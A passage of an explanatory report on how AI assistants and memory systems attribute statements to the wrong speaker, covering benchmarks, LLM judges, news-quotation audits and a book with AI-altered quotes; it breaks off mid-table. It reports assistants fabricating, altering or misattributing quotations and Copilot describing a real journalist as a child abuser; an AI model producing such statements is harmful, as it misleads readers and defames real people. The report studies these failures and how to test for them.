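Memory errors also arise when people share an assistant meant for one person. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* covers 58 studies of such situations. In homes, care settings and cars, assistants could attach one person's conversation history to another and then personalise answers for the wrong user. In one case the confusion came from a server's temporary storage rather than the language model, because the storage did not distinguish between two people running the same application separately.

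The review counts 118 examples of risk, which include privacy and control of resources as well as attribution. For 32, researchers had built or tested a response. For another 70, they had only proposed one, such as storing every message with its author and reply links.

One tested approach is to recognise each person by voice and keep a separate profile for each. This should help with personal preferences, as long as the software can tell the voices apart. The review found no test of whether this still works when two users sound alike. Separate profiles also don't determine where to store a remark about someone else. If Carla tells the kitchen speaker that Dev is allergic to nuts, the assistant could recognise her voice perfectly and still store the allergy in her profile.

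## What long-context and retrieval benchmarks measure, and how to test attribution

Developers cite benchmark scores to show that a model can read long conversations or that a memory system can search them. A high score is good evidence of accurate speaker attribution only if the benchmark's texts have three or more speakers, some of its questions depend on who spoke, and those questions are scored separately. Most widely used benchmarks fail at least one of these conditions.

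### Needle tests and masked names

A needle-in-a-haystack test hides a short piece of information in a long, irrelevant text and asks the model to find it. *∞BENCH* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), usually called InfiniteBench, includes a version with a five-digit pass key hidden in about 122,000 tokens. GPT-4 found it every time. But the pass key has no speaker, and nothing else in the text resembles it. In the residents' thread about Lee, several messages concern the same accusation, and a model has to find the right one and connect it to a name.

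A harder task in the same benchmark is closer to attribution. The model receives a long list of paired random codes and has to return the code paired with a given one. GPT-4 scored 89 percent and Claude 2 65.4 percent. Newer tests mostly use longer inputs or require more precision. *VELC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated in July 2026) tests whether a model can find a figure in up to a million tokens and compare it with a claim, which also involves no speakers.

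InfiniteBench also tests whether a model can identify a character whose name has been masked. Zhang and colleagues took 200 film and drama scripts, averaging about 104,000 tokens, and masked one occurrence of a character's name in each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Pass key | Masked name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 8.5 |
| Kimi-Chat | 98.1 | 11.5 |
| Claude 2 | 97.8 | 46.5 |
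| YaRN-Mistral | 92.7 | 7.5 |

These models date from 2023, so the scores don't describe current ones, but the gap shows that a needle test reveals little about other kinds of reading. The masked-name task is also an imperfect test of attribution, because the mask can cover any occurrence of a name, including one in the middle of somebody's line, although most names in a script are presumably speaker labels. Zhang and colleagues replaced the main characters' names in their novels to stop models from answering from memory, but they don't describe doing the same for the scripts, so a model that remembers a film could have an advantage.

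More importantly, the task removes the speaker label, so it measures how well a model can infer a missing speaker from context. Summarising a labelled thread depends on reading the labels, and a model could be good at inferring speakers but bad at reading labels, or the reverse.

### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

LoCoMo is one of the most widely used tests of conversational memory. To build it, Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) had language models write ten conversations, each between two people and about 600 turns long, and had human annotators correct them (*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*). Of the benchmark's 1,986 questions, 446 are trick questions, which the paper calls adversarial. The model should reply to these that the conversation doesn't contain the answer. A trick question about the residents' thread might be "What did Ana say about the retraction?",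 when only Ben mentioned the retraction.

On the trick questions, people scored 89.4, GPT-4 Turbo 15.7 and Claude 3 Sonnet 2.5. Maharana and colleagues report that the long-context models were especially prone to assigning dialogue or events to the wrong speaker. Showing GPT-3.5 Turbo 16,000 tokens of the conversation instead of 4,000 raised its overall score from 23.9 to 35.9 but lowered its score on the trick questions from 34.8 to 14.8.

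Part of that drop is unrelated to speakers. A model that sees only a quarter of the conversation often finds nothing relevant and declines to answer, which is the correct response to a trick question. Llama 3, which could read only 4,000 tokens, scored 80.0 on the trick questions and 17.0 on ordinary questions about a single session. The trick questions therefore measure both attribution and how readily a model answers "I don't know".

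Later studies often leave them out. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), *AMA* (2026) and *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) all use only the remaining 1,540 questions. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) explains that most of the systems it compares don't support such questions, and that the questions mainly test whether a system can recognise that there is no answer. Both reasons are fair, but the omission removes the 22 percent of LoCoMo most likely to expose a speaker swap, so a recent LoCoMo score is weaker evidence about attribution than the original paper suggests.

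The answer key also contains speaker errors. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found 99 mistakes in the key for the 1,540 questions, 24 of which credit a statement to the wrong speaker. A system that tracked speakers perfectly would lose about 1.6 percentage points for contradicting the key.

LongMemEval, the usual alternative, uses conversations between one user and an assistant. Its standard version has about 500 questions, each with a chat history of around 115,000 tokens. According to *Hippocampus* (2026), the benchmark tests five abilities: extracting information, reasoning across sessions, reasoning about time, tracking changed facts, and declining to answer. Speaker attribution is not among them. Yang and colleagues point out that the author label carries no information in such a conversation, because the two parties alternate.

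The scores on both benchmarks also combine all kinds of mistakes. In *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), for example, an LLM judge marks each answer as correct or incorrect, so naming the wrong person and giving the wrong date both score zero.

### Meetings and group chats

*ELITR-Bench* (Thonet, Rozen and Besacier, 2024) has 271 questions about 18 real English-language meetings, mostly on language technology. Of these questions, 96 begin with "Who" or are equivalent to a "Who" question. The transcripts come from speech recognition, with light human correction. On the test set, GPT-4o scored 8.68 out of 10 on "Who" questions and 8.12 on "What" questions, and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters scored 8.18 and 7.53. On average, "Who" questions seemed slightly easier than the others.

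These results don't establish that the models rarely name the wrong speaker. A "Who" question can be about who will do a task or who is visiting, rather than who said something. A GPT-4 judge also gave each answer a single rating from 1 to 10 for its closeness to a reference answer, and Thonet and colleagues found that this judge may not reliably distinguish more than three levels of quality. The published scores don't show whether an average of 8.68 comes from many slightly imperfect answers or from a few that name the wrong person.

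The benchmark also tests how models cope with speech recognition errors by replacing some words in transcripts with similar words. The altered transcripts don't simulate diarization errors, which attribute remarks to the wrong speaker.

More recent meeting evaluations have the same limitation. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) describes a competition that reused the ELITR-Bench questions, in English and in Czech translation. *MeetBench-XL* (2026) rates answers on factual accuracy, fit to the user's need, conciseness, structure and completeness. Naming the wrong speaker would presumably lower the accuracy rating, but so would other factual errors, such as a wrong number.

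*GroupChat-Bench* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024, since updated with models from 2026) comes closer to testing attribution because it changes people's names. It uses scripts from *Friends*, *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office* as a substitute for private group chats, with about 350,000 tokens of dialogue from each series. The questions come from fan quizzes and a database of relationships between the characters, and the model chooses among four answers and "I don't know".

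Models' training data covers these series, so the standard version gives every character a new name. Another version swaps the characters' names, so that Joey becomes Monica and Monica becomes Joey, and recall from training then leads to wrong answers. The table shows accuracy on *Friends*, averaged across three models (Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS), for four of the six systems that supplied them with passages.

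| System | Original names | New names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 66.3 | 65.1 | 62.0 |
| Mem0 | 72.6 | 68.3 | 67.0 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 66.8 |
| GroupChat-Mem | 75.2 | 73.4 | 71.6 |

Mem0 lost 5.6 points between the original and the swapped names, so expectations from training affect answers about who did what. However, the names are swapped throughout the script, so all of "Monica's" lines are Joey's and still fit together. A model that ignored the label on a line and picked the person whose other lines fit it best would still do well. The swap therefore reveals reliance on memories of the series, but not reliance on what a speaker would plausibly say.

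Accuracy also fell as more people took part in the relevant scenes. Even when the models received exactly the scenes they needed, they answered only 77 to 86 percent of questions correctly. Adding the relevant entries from the relationship database raised accuracy to 91–97 percent, but many of the questions came from that database, so the entries often effectively gave the answer.

This table compares these benchmarks with others that appeared in earlier sections.

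| Benchmark | Three or more speakers? | Questions about who spoke? | Separate attribution score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-key tests | No speakers | No | No |
| InfiniteBench, masked names | Yes | Mostly, with the label removed | Yes |
| LoCoMo | No, two | Partly, through trick questions | No |
| LongMemEval | No, user and assistant | Not as a category | No |
| ELITR-Bench | Yes | Some of the "Who" questions | No |
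| GroupChat-Bench | Yes | Mostly about events and relationships | No |
| GroupMemBench | Yes | Answers can depend on who is asking | No |
| EverMemBench | Yes | Needed for some linked facts | No |
| SocialMemBench | Yes | Yes | Yes, 80 questions |
| M3-SLU | In some recordings | Yes | Yes |
| DIAL-SUMMER | No, two | Summaries, not questions | Yes, as an error type |
| MeetingProbe | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an error type |

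The benchmarks that score attribution separately are mostly recent and not widely used. For speech, *HEAR Who Said What* makes attribution its main subject and argues that earlier speech benchmarks only partly isolate it. The two best-known memory tests, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, use conversations with only two speakers.

### How a wrong name passes the usual checks

Suppose someone asks an assistant about the residents' thread, and it links to the thread and replies, "Ana said that the newspaper had retracted the story", when it was Ben who said so. Developers have several automatic checks for answers like this, but most would miss the error.

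| Check | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval recall | Whether the search found the relevant messages | Pass |
| Document-level citation check | Whether the linked page mentions the retraction | Pass |
| Loose faithfulness score | Whether the facts in the answer occur in the source | Pass |
| Strict entailment check | Whether the labelled message implies the whole sentence | Fail |

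Retrieval recall is the share of relevant passages that the search returns:

recall at *k* = relevant passages among the top *k* results / all relevant passages

If Ben's message is the only relevant one and the search returns it, recall is 100 percent, whatever the model then writes. When Maharana and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the top 50 turns instead of the top 5 on LoCoMo's trick questions, recall rose from 43.9 to 72.5 percent, but the answer score fell from 21.5 to 9.9. The extra turns included more of the material that made the wrong answer seem right. The model scored 32.5 when it received five short statements about the speakers instead of raw turns, even though recall was only 37.7 percent.

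A loose faithfulness score can miss the error because many such scores split a text into small facts and check each one separately against the source. The false sentence about Ana might become "Ana wrote about the newspaper's story" and "The newspaper retracted the story". What Ana wrote supports the first, and Ben's message supports the second. Both pass, and the score never checks the false connection between them.

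Entailment is a stricter relation between two texts. The first entails the second if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. For the check to work here, the software has to compare the complete claim with the message and its label:

- Source: Ben wrote, "They retracted that story."
- Claim: Ana said that the newspaper had retracted the story.

The source doesn't support the claim, so the claim correctly fails the check. If the software strips the speaker labels first, the check has nothing to compare the name with. Quotations need similar care, because a check that treats everything in Ben's message as his own words would accept a quoter error, in which words he only quoted are attributed to him.

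A strict check can also catch dropped attribution, because "Ana wrote that a newspaper says Lee took bribes" does not entail "Lee took bribes". A lenient judge might accept the second statement because all its words are in the thread.

### A test that isolates attribution

The most informative test changes who said something while keeping the words the same. A researcher writes a conversation in which two people could plausibly have made a certain remark, then prepares three versions:

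| Version | Label on "They retracted that story" | Correct answer to "Who said so?" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ben | Ben |
| Swapped | Carla | Carla |
| Unlabelled | None | The text doesn't show it |

When swapping the speaker labels, the researcher also has to change names inside the messages. In the residents' thread, Carla's next message is "I agree with Ben", so exchanging only the labels would make Ben agree with himself. In the unlabelled version, the same message would identify Ben, so the researcher has to remove either the name or the whole message. Signatures and greetings cause similar problems. The characters should also have invented names, because the results from GroupChat-Bench show that familiar names affect the answers.

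Both speakers have to be plausible, or a model can guess the answer from the content. For example, if Ben is a journalist and Carla has never mentioned the newspaper, a model can name Ben in the original without reading the label. A researcher can also add items in which one speaker is much more plausible. If accuracy drops when the label names the less plausible speaker, the model is partly guessing from content.

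A simple model of the guessing shows why the two labelled versions need to be scored as a pair. Suppose a model follows the label with probability *q*, independently in each version, and otherwise always names the person it expects. In the version where the label agrees with the expectation, it is always right. In the other version, it is right only when it follows the label. Therefore:

average accuracy = (1 + *q*) / 2

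share of pairs with both answers right = *q*

A model with 90 percent average accuracy follows the label only 80 percent of the time. A model that ignores labels still averages 50 percent but gets no pairs right. The pair score therefore gives no credit to a model that guesses the speaker from expectation and happens to be right. *HEAR Who Said What* uses the same idea with cloned voices.

The unlabelled version shows which speaker the model picks by default and whether it answers that the speaker can't be determined. If it names Ben in 95 percent of the unlabelled conversations, it will probably also invent an attribution when a chunk has no speaker name. A reader would want the model to decline to name a speaker in the unlabelled version and follow the labels in the other two.

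A test should score content and speaker separately. Suppose a model answers 200 questions about what was said and by whom. It gets the content right in 180 answers, and 171 of those also name the right speaker. Its content score is 90 percent, and its speaker score on those 180 answers is 95 percent. A combined score of 85.5 percent would not show whether the developer should work on comprehension or attribution. The test should also include both "What did Ben say?" and "Who said it?" questions, since models may use different signals for each.

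Developers who want a test based on real meetings can start with MeetingProbe, which Khairy and colleagues released with transcript identifiers, questions, answers and a category for each failure. About 168 of the failures are speaker misattributions. Rerunning those questions would show whether a new version of an assistant still makes the same mistakes, but not how often it makes mistakes in everyday use.

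### Measuring a small error rate

For summaries and other free text, the appropriate measure is the attribution error rate, the share of attributed claims that name the wrong speaker.

Evaluators should report the number of claims that name a speaker alongside the error rate, because a model can lower its error rate by writing "a resident said" whenever it is unsure. This may be sensible in moderation, but it makes a summary useless if the model does it everywhere.

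Even a large sample can fail to detect a small error rate. If the true rate is *p* and the errors are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* claims is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model misattributes 1 percent of claims, the chance that it makes no errors in 300 claims is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. So a perfect result on 300 claims is still compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with an error rate of almost 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after *n* claims without an error is 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 claims without an error. Correct answers to all 96 of ELITR-Bench's "Who" questions would leave error rates of up to about 3 percent possible, even if they were all about who spoke.

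In practice the uncertainty is larger, because attribution errors come in clusters, as when one wrong speaker label affects a whole meeting. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the sample to an effective size:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of claims from each meeting, and *ρ* measures how strongly errors in the same meeting are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose the 300 claims come from ten meetings, 30 from each, and *ρ* is 0.1. The effective sample is then only 77 claims, and finding zero errors would be compatible with an error rate of up to 3.8 percent. Drawing the 300 claims from 30 meetings, ten from each, would give better evidence.

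Comparing two good models takes even more data. A researcher would need roughly 4,700 independent claims from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent. People can't easily check that many by hand, so researchers use LLM judges.

### How well LLM judges detect wrong speakers

Ramnath and colleagues tested four judges on the DIAL-SUMMER summaries, in which human annotators had already marked the errors. Each judge received a definition of the error and some examples, then decided whether each sentence contained that error. The table shows balanced accuracy for whole summaries, which is the average of the percentage of faulty summaries the judge flagged and the percentage of sound ones it passed. Guessing would score 50.

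| Judge | Speaker misattribution | Dropped attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5 | 70.8 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 69.7 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 58.7 | 57.4 |

A balanced accuracy of 73 could mean that a judge catches 60 percent of the faulty summaries and passes 86 percent of the sound ones. That is useful for sorting summaries but not for certifying them. Only GPT-5 was much better than chance at detecting dropped attribution. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the conversations had only two parties, and meetings with more people would probably be harder to judge.

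Khairy and colleagues report much better results for MARC, the judge they built for MeetingProbe. They argue that standard LLM judges miss errors specific to meetings, including speaker misattribution, so they instructed MARC to count misattribution as a failure of faithfulness. They tested MARC by planting one factual error in each of 239 good answers. It caught 91.6 percent of the errors, including nearly all the speaker swaps, but only 79 percent of the changed numbers.

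Planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. GPT-5.2 both wrote the false versions and served as the judge, and a deliberate swap in an otherwise correct answer may contradict the transcript more plainly than a model's natural mistakes do. MARC had also given all the original answers high scores, so the experiment could measure missed errors but not false alarms.

A separate test used 90 answers of varying quality, from meetings that played no part in MARC's design. MARC's precision was 0.85, meaning that 85 percent of the answers it flagged were faulty. Its recall was 0.81, meaning that it flagged 81 percent of the faulty answers, for a combined F1 score of 0.83. These figures cover every kind of failure, including incomplete answers, so they do not show how well MARC detects wrong speakers in particular. Three Claude judges supplied the reference ratings, which the researchers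 then audited.

Judges can be much worse than this. The audit by penfieldlabs gave deliberately wrong answers to the GPT-4o-mini judge commonly used for LoCoMo. The judge caught about 89 percent of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.8 percent of vague answers that mentioned the right topic and missed every detail. A benchmark with such a judge rewards a system for answering vaguely instead of naming someone.

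### Why most flags can be false

A precision of 0.85 does not carry over to everyday use, where errors are much rarer than in a test set with many deliberately bad answers. Suppose a judge with MARC's recall of 81 percent checks 10,000 attributed claims, of which 1 percent name the wrong speaker, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct claims. The 5 percent is an assumption, because Khairy and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate.

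| | Claims | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | 100 | 81 |
| Right speaker | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 576 |

Only 81 of the 576 flags are right, or 14 percent. In general, with *π* as the true error rate, *r* as recall and *f* as the false-alarm rate:

share of flags that are right = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The assumed false-alarm rate of 5 percent is, if anything, too low. A third of the 90 test answers were deliberately degraded. If those were the only faulty ones, a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.81 would imply a false-alarm rate of about 7 percent, and at that rate only 10 percent of the flags would be right. If more of the answers were faulty, the implied false-alarm rate would be higher.

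A person reviewing the flags would still have 576 claims to check instead of 10,000, and would find 81 of the 100 errors. A second judge could shorten the list further. If it had the same rates and made its mistakes independently, 73 percent of the claims flagged by both judges would be real errors, but those claims would include only 66 of the 100 errors. Two models that tend to make mistakes on the same passages would not be independent, so the gain would be smaller.

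The flags are also a poor estimate of the error rate. In the example, the judge flags 5.8 percent of the claims, nearly six times the true rate. A researcher who knows *r* and *f* can correct for this:

estimated error rate = (share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

With the right values, the formula returns 1 percent. But if the researcher believes *f* is 4 percent when it is really 5, the estimate becomes 2.3 percent. To measure a rate this small with a judge, the researcher therefore has to measure the judge's false alarm rate very accurately, which means having people check a large sample of mostly correct claims.

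The swapped-label test avoids most of this difficulty because its designer already knows the right name. If the model gives the speaker and the content in separate fields, a script can check the name by exact match, and the LLM judge has to assess only the content.

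## Quotations in AI news answers and AI-assisted writing

An international audit in 2025 found significant problems with the quotations in 12 percent of the AI answers that included them. Its results don't show how many of those quotations were attributed to the wrong speaker. Direct quotations should be among the easiest statements to attribute, because a news article normally prints the speaker's name beside the words.

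### The BBC and EBU audits

The BBC ran the first large audit in December 2024 and published it the following February. It put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and asked them to use BBC articles where possible (Tobitt, 2025, *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*). BBC journalists with expertise in each topic rated the answers and found significant problems of some kind in 51 percent.

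Sixty-two answers cited quotations from the BBC. The journalists found eight quotations that differed from the cited article or didn't appear in it, which the BBC reported as an error rate of 13 percent. This rate is the number of faulty quotations divided by the number of answers, so it isn't strictly the share of quotations or of answers that had errors. It also seems to leave out quotations that are copied exactly but credited to the wrong person, since their wording matches the article.

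The BBC then worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, on a larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants, in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?", and were not chosen to trip the assistants up. Without knowing which assistant had written each answer, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers. They found that 45 percent had a significant problem, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader.

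Sourcing was the most common weakness, with significant problems in 31 percent of answers. The problems included missing links and links to pages that didn't support the claim. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, and no other assistant exceeded 24 percent.

The journalists rated direct quotations separately. The table covers only answers that contained at least one.

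| | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with quotations | 190 | 262 | 311 | 290 | 1,053 |
| Significant problem (%) | 4 | 11 | 11 | 20 | 12 |
| Minor problem (%) | 23 | 25 | 26 | 36 | 28 |
| Journalist couldn't tell (%) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 5 |

A quotation passed only if the words matched the cited source and the answer named the right person. The 12 percent therefore combines invented words, altered words and wrong speakers. At most 12 percent of these answers had a seriously misleading speaker error in a direct quotation, and the true share could be much lower. The BBC's 13 percent apparently excludes wrong speakers, so the two figures can't show whether quotations improved between the audits.

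The EBU could probably separate the errors without a new study. The journalists described each significant problem in their own words, and only 128 answers had a significant problem with quotations, so someone could read and sort those descriptions in a few days.

On another rating, 6.5 percent of answers had significant problems distinguishing opinion from fact. This rating has the same limitation, because it does not separate opinions stated as fact without attribution from opinions credited to the wrong person or organisation.

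The broadcasters compared the BBC's results from the two rounds. Significant problems of any kind fell from 51 to 37 percent of answers, and significant failures to distinguish opinion from fact fell from 12 to 3 percent. The second round used free versions of the assistants, while the first used paid versions of three of them, which makes the improvement more impressive. But the second round was also less likely to include fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants.

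### Misattributed, altered and invented quotations

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide for developers and newsrooms, separates the kinds of quotation error but gives examples instead of counts. The examples in this table come from the two EBU publications.

| What the assistant wrote | What the journalists found | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Volodymyr Zelensky called the minerals deal "balanced and fair" (ChatGPT) | Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, said it | Misattributed (speaker swap) |
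| "According to VRT NWS", the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia (Gemini) | The Belgian broadcaster was quoting an economist, Tom Simonts | Misattributed (quoter error) |
| Justin Trudeau spoke of a "stupid trade war" (ChatGPT) | He said "It's a very stupid thing to do" | Altered |
| A union leader said her members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" (Perplexity) | She said they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" | Altered |
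| A Birmingham City Council spokesperson described measures to support its staff (Perplexity) | The words were not in the cited source or anywhere else the journalists looked | Apparently fabricated |

In the Zelensky case, the article ChatGPT cited named the right speaker, so the search had succeeded and the error arose when the model used the article.

The quoter error harms the outlet as well as the speaker. Simonts loses credit for his opinion, and VRT, which is supposed to be impartial, appears to be promoting a company. The toolkit includes similar cases from other broadcasters. In one, Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with a finding about climate change and forest fires that came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London.

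Some attributions mislead without naming the wrong person. Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that the commentator was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance. The toolkit puts this in the same category as the Zelensky misquotation, so calculating a rate of wrong speakers from that category would require separating those cases from the others.

Omitting attribution can also make a quoted opinion look like a fact. Copilot stated that NATO membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history", which was the opinion of a politician, Alexandr Vondra, in a Czech Radio interview.

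### Audits in 2026

The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, but no repeat seems to have appeared in 2026. Two independent audits tested newer systems in different ways.

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, had the AI features of three web browsers summarize 13,777 American news articles, producing 41,331 summaries. A language model split each summary into sentences and compared them with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8 percent of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5 percent. The remaining 14.7 percent could not be verified from the article. The supported share was highest for Microsoft Edge, at 88.3 percent, and lowest for Google Chrome, at 76.6 percent.

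The researchers also read 90 summaries closely and found that errors came mostly from imprecise rewording or added background, and rarely from pure invention. Imprecise rewording is a likely source of speaker swaps, since a model that shortens two people's statements into one sentence can easily attribute both to the same person.

Xia and colleagues conclude that AI summaries are more accurate than earlier audits by journalists suggested. Part of the difference comes from counting sentences instead of whole answers. The 90 summaries averaged almost ten sentences each. If each sentence had an independent 2.5 percent chance of contradicting the article, about 22 percent of summaries would contain at least one contradiction. The EBU's journalists found significant inaccuracies in 20 percent of answers. The calculation is rough, because errors tend to cluster and some contradictions are trivial,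 but the two studies may disagree less than they seem to. The browsers also had an easier task because they didn't need to search for the article.

The other audit, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), included the search. It put 2,100 multiple-choice questions, based on same-day BBC reports in six languages, to six chatbots over two weeks in February. Some questions asked for exact quotes, and the wrong options included misattributions. Four of the chatbots answered more than 90 percent of all questions correctly, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6 percent, but the best systems' accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percent when they had to answer without options.

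More than 70 percent of the errors occurred because the chatbot found the wrong source or no relevant one. When it found the right source, it usually gave the right answer, which suggests that chatbots in 2026 were fairly good at reading a news article. However, the overall scores combine quotations with dates, places and numbers, so they are only indirect evidence about speaker attribution.

Suzgun and colleagues also planted false details in questions. Chatbots answered 88 to 96 percent of ordinary questions correctly, but only 19 to 70 percent of those with false details. A wrong speaker can be a false detail of this kind. If a user asks why Zelensky called the deal "balanced and fair", an assistant that accepts the question will repeat the user's misattribution and may invent reasons why he said it.

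### Naming the wrong publisher

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the article an excerpt came from. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original within the first three results.

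The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37 percent, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94 percent. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer. The researchers asked each tool about each excerpt only once, and all the tools are now out of date.

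Naming the wrong publisher or linking to the wrong document is a different error from naming the wrong speaker. For three of the ten *Texas Tribune* excerpts, for example, Perplexity Pro linked to syndicated copies. This deprives the *Tribune* of credit and readers, but it doesn't change who said what in the article. The Tow Center's 60 percent error rate therefore doesn't measure how often the tools would have named the wrong speaker.

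The two errors overlap when an assistant treats the publisher as the speaker, as Gemini did with VRT. Phrases such as "according to" make this confusion more likely because they can introduce either the person who holds an opinion or the outlet that reported it.

The Tow Center doesn't appear to have repeated the test. Its CJR article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) examines a related failure, in which a chatbot can search the web but doesn't. Hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT told *Wired* that this had not happened. Two days later it searched and answered the same question correctly. A chatbot that doesn't search has no access to what anyone said that day, so it can only decline to quote them or make up a quotation.

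### Twenty-six quotations in a book about truth

Errors in a chatbot's answer usually reach one reader, unless a writer publishes them. Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects people's sense of reality, came out in May 2026. Five days later, a *New York Times* reporter asked him for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The newspaper soon reported that the book contained quotes that AI had made up.

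In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) says that he wrote the book himself but used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. He found 26 quotations in it that didn't hold up. The book has more than 400 citations, but a citation need not include a quotation, so these figures don't give an error rate.

Some of the 26 are altered quotations rather than fabrications, since Rosenbaum writes that the AI "fixed" some quotes. He also says that the journalist Kara Swisher never said the words the book credited to her. They may have been invented, as the *Times* headline suggests, or someone else may have said them. The DARPA quotation is harder to classify because a reader can't ask an anonymous speaker whether the words are genuine.

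The book went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. According to Rosenbaum, the editors caught obvious errors, such as dead links and quotes with no source, but missed some that read smoothly. Editors who improve a text sentence by sentence have little reason to question a fluent quotation attributed to a plausible speaker.

He asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply in his article as a quotation from "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The label names the chatbot correctly, but readers could easily take the reply for OpenAI's official view, and a chatbot isn't a spokesperson for the company that made it.

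In journalism, the retracted Ars Technica article is a clearer case of fabrication. Some sites fabricate both the quotations and the speakers. In June 2026, EFF reported in an article republished by Techdirt that the site News-USA Today had quoted five EFF experts in two months, none of whom exist. After EFF contacted the site, the site published quotes from a fictional executive director. EFF suspects AI but did not establish how the site produced the quotations.

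### Checking the words and the speaker

A useful check has two steps. The first is to find the quoted words in the source, and the second is to read enough of the surrounding text to establish who said them. The combined results also classify the error:

| Words in the source | Speaker in the source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Same | Accurate |
| Identical | Different | Misattributed |
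| Similar | Same | Altered |
| Similar | Different | Altered and misattributed |
| Not found | Unknown | Fabricated, or taken from another source |

Software can do the first step easily, but a word-overlap score can be higher for a misattributed quotation than for a correctly attributed one, as it can in summaries. In Perplexity's altered quotation, union members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". Only 5 of those 12 words occur in the original sentence, although the meaning is similar and the speaker is right. ChatGPT credited "balanced and fair" to the wrong person, but all three words match the source.

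Whether a check catches a misquotation also depends on the source used. ChatGPT's version of Trudeau's remark probably came from news outlets that had said he denounced a "stupid" trade war, so comparing it with one of those articles might not have revealed the error that a recording would. Translation also makes checking harder, because even an accurate translation of a quotation from Ukrainian into Lithuanian won't match the original word for word.

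A check limited to text in quotation marks will miss some errors. For example, it would miss that Copilot stated Vondra's opinion about NATO as fact. The US broadcaster NPR also found Perplexity using a source's exact words without quotation marks.

Writers who use AI to polish a draft also need to check that it hasn't changed their quotations. Software can do this by saving each quotation with its speaker's name before the edit and flagging any changes afterwards. This would catch the kind of "fix" Rosenbaum describes, but not a quotation that was wrong from the start. To catch that, the writer has to return to the source or ask the speaker, as Rosenbaum did when he texted Swisher to confirm the wording for the new edition.

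There is little evidence of how many errors such checks prevent. The EBU's journalists found fabricated, altered and misattributed quotations by comparing answers with sources, but some reported that a single answer could take several hours to check, and few readers would spend that long. Automating the search for the quoted words would leave people more time to check who said them, which requires more judgment.

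## How a wrong attribution becomes a false statement about a real person

An assistant that credits a remark to the wrong politician usually does little damage, but the same kind of mistake in an answer about a crime can present the reporter, witness or accuser as the criminal, even if every page the assistant used was accurate.

In 2024, Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had reported on trials for years, asked Microsoft's Copilot about himself. It described him as a child abuser, among other things, although he had only written about such cases. He filed a criminal complaint, but prosecutors declined to pursue it because no human had written the accusations.

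### From a court report to an accusation

The likely route from article to accusation is easiest to follow in an invented example:

> By Nina Roth. A court has convicted Karl Fink of stealing €40,000 from a charity. Tom Weber, its treasurer, had reported the theft.

Fink committed the theft, Weber reported it and Roth wrote about it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot who Nina Roth is.

| Step | What can go wrong |
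|---|---|
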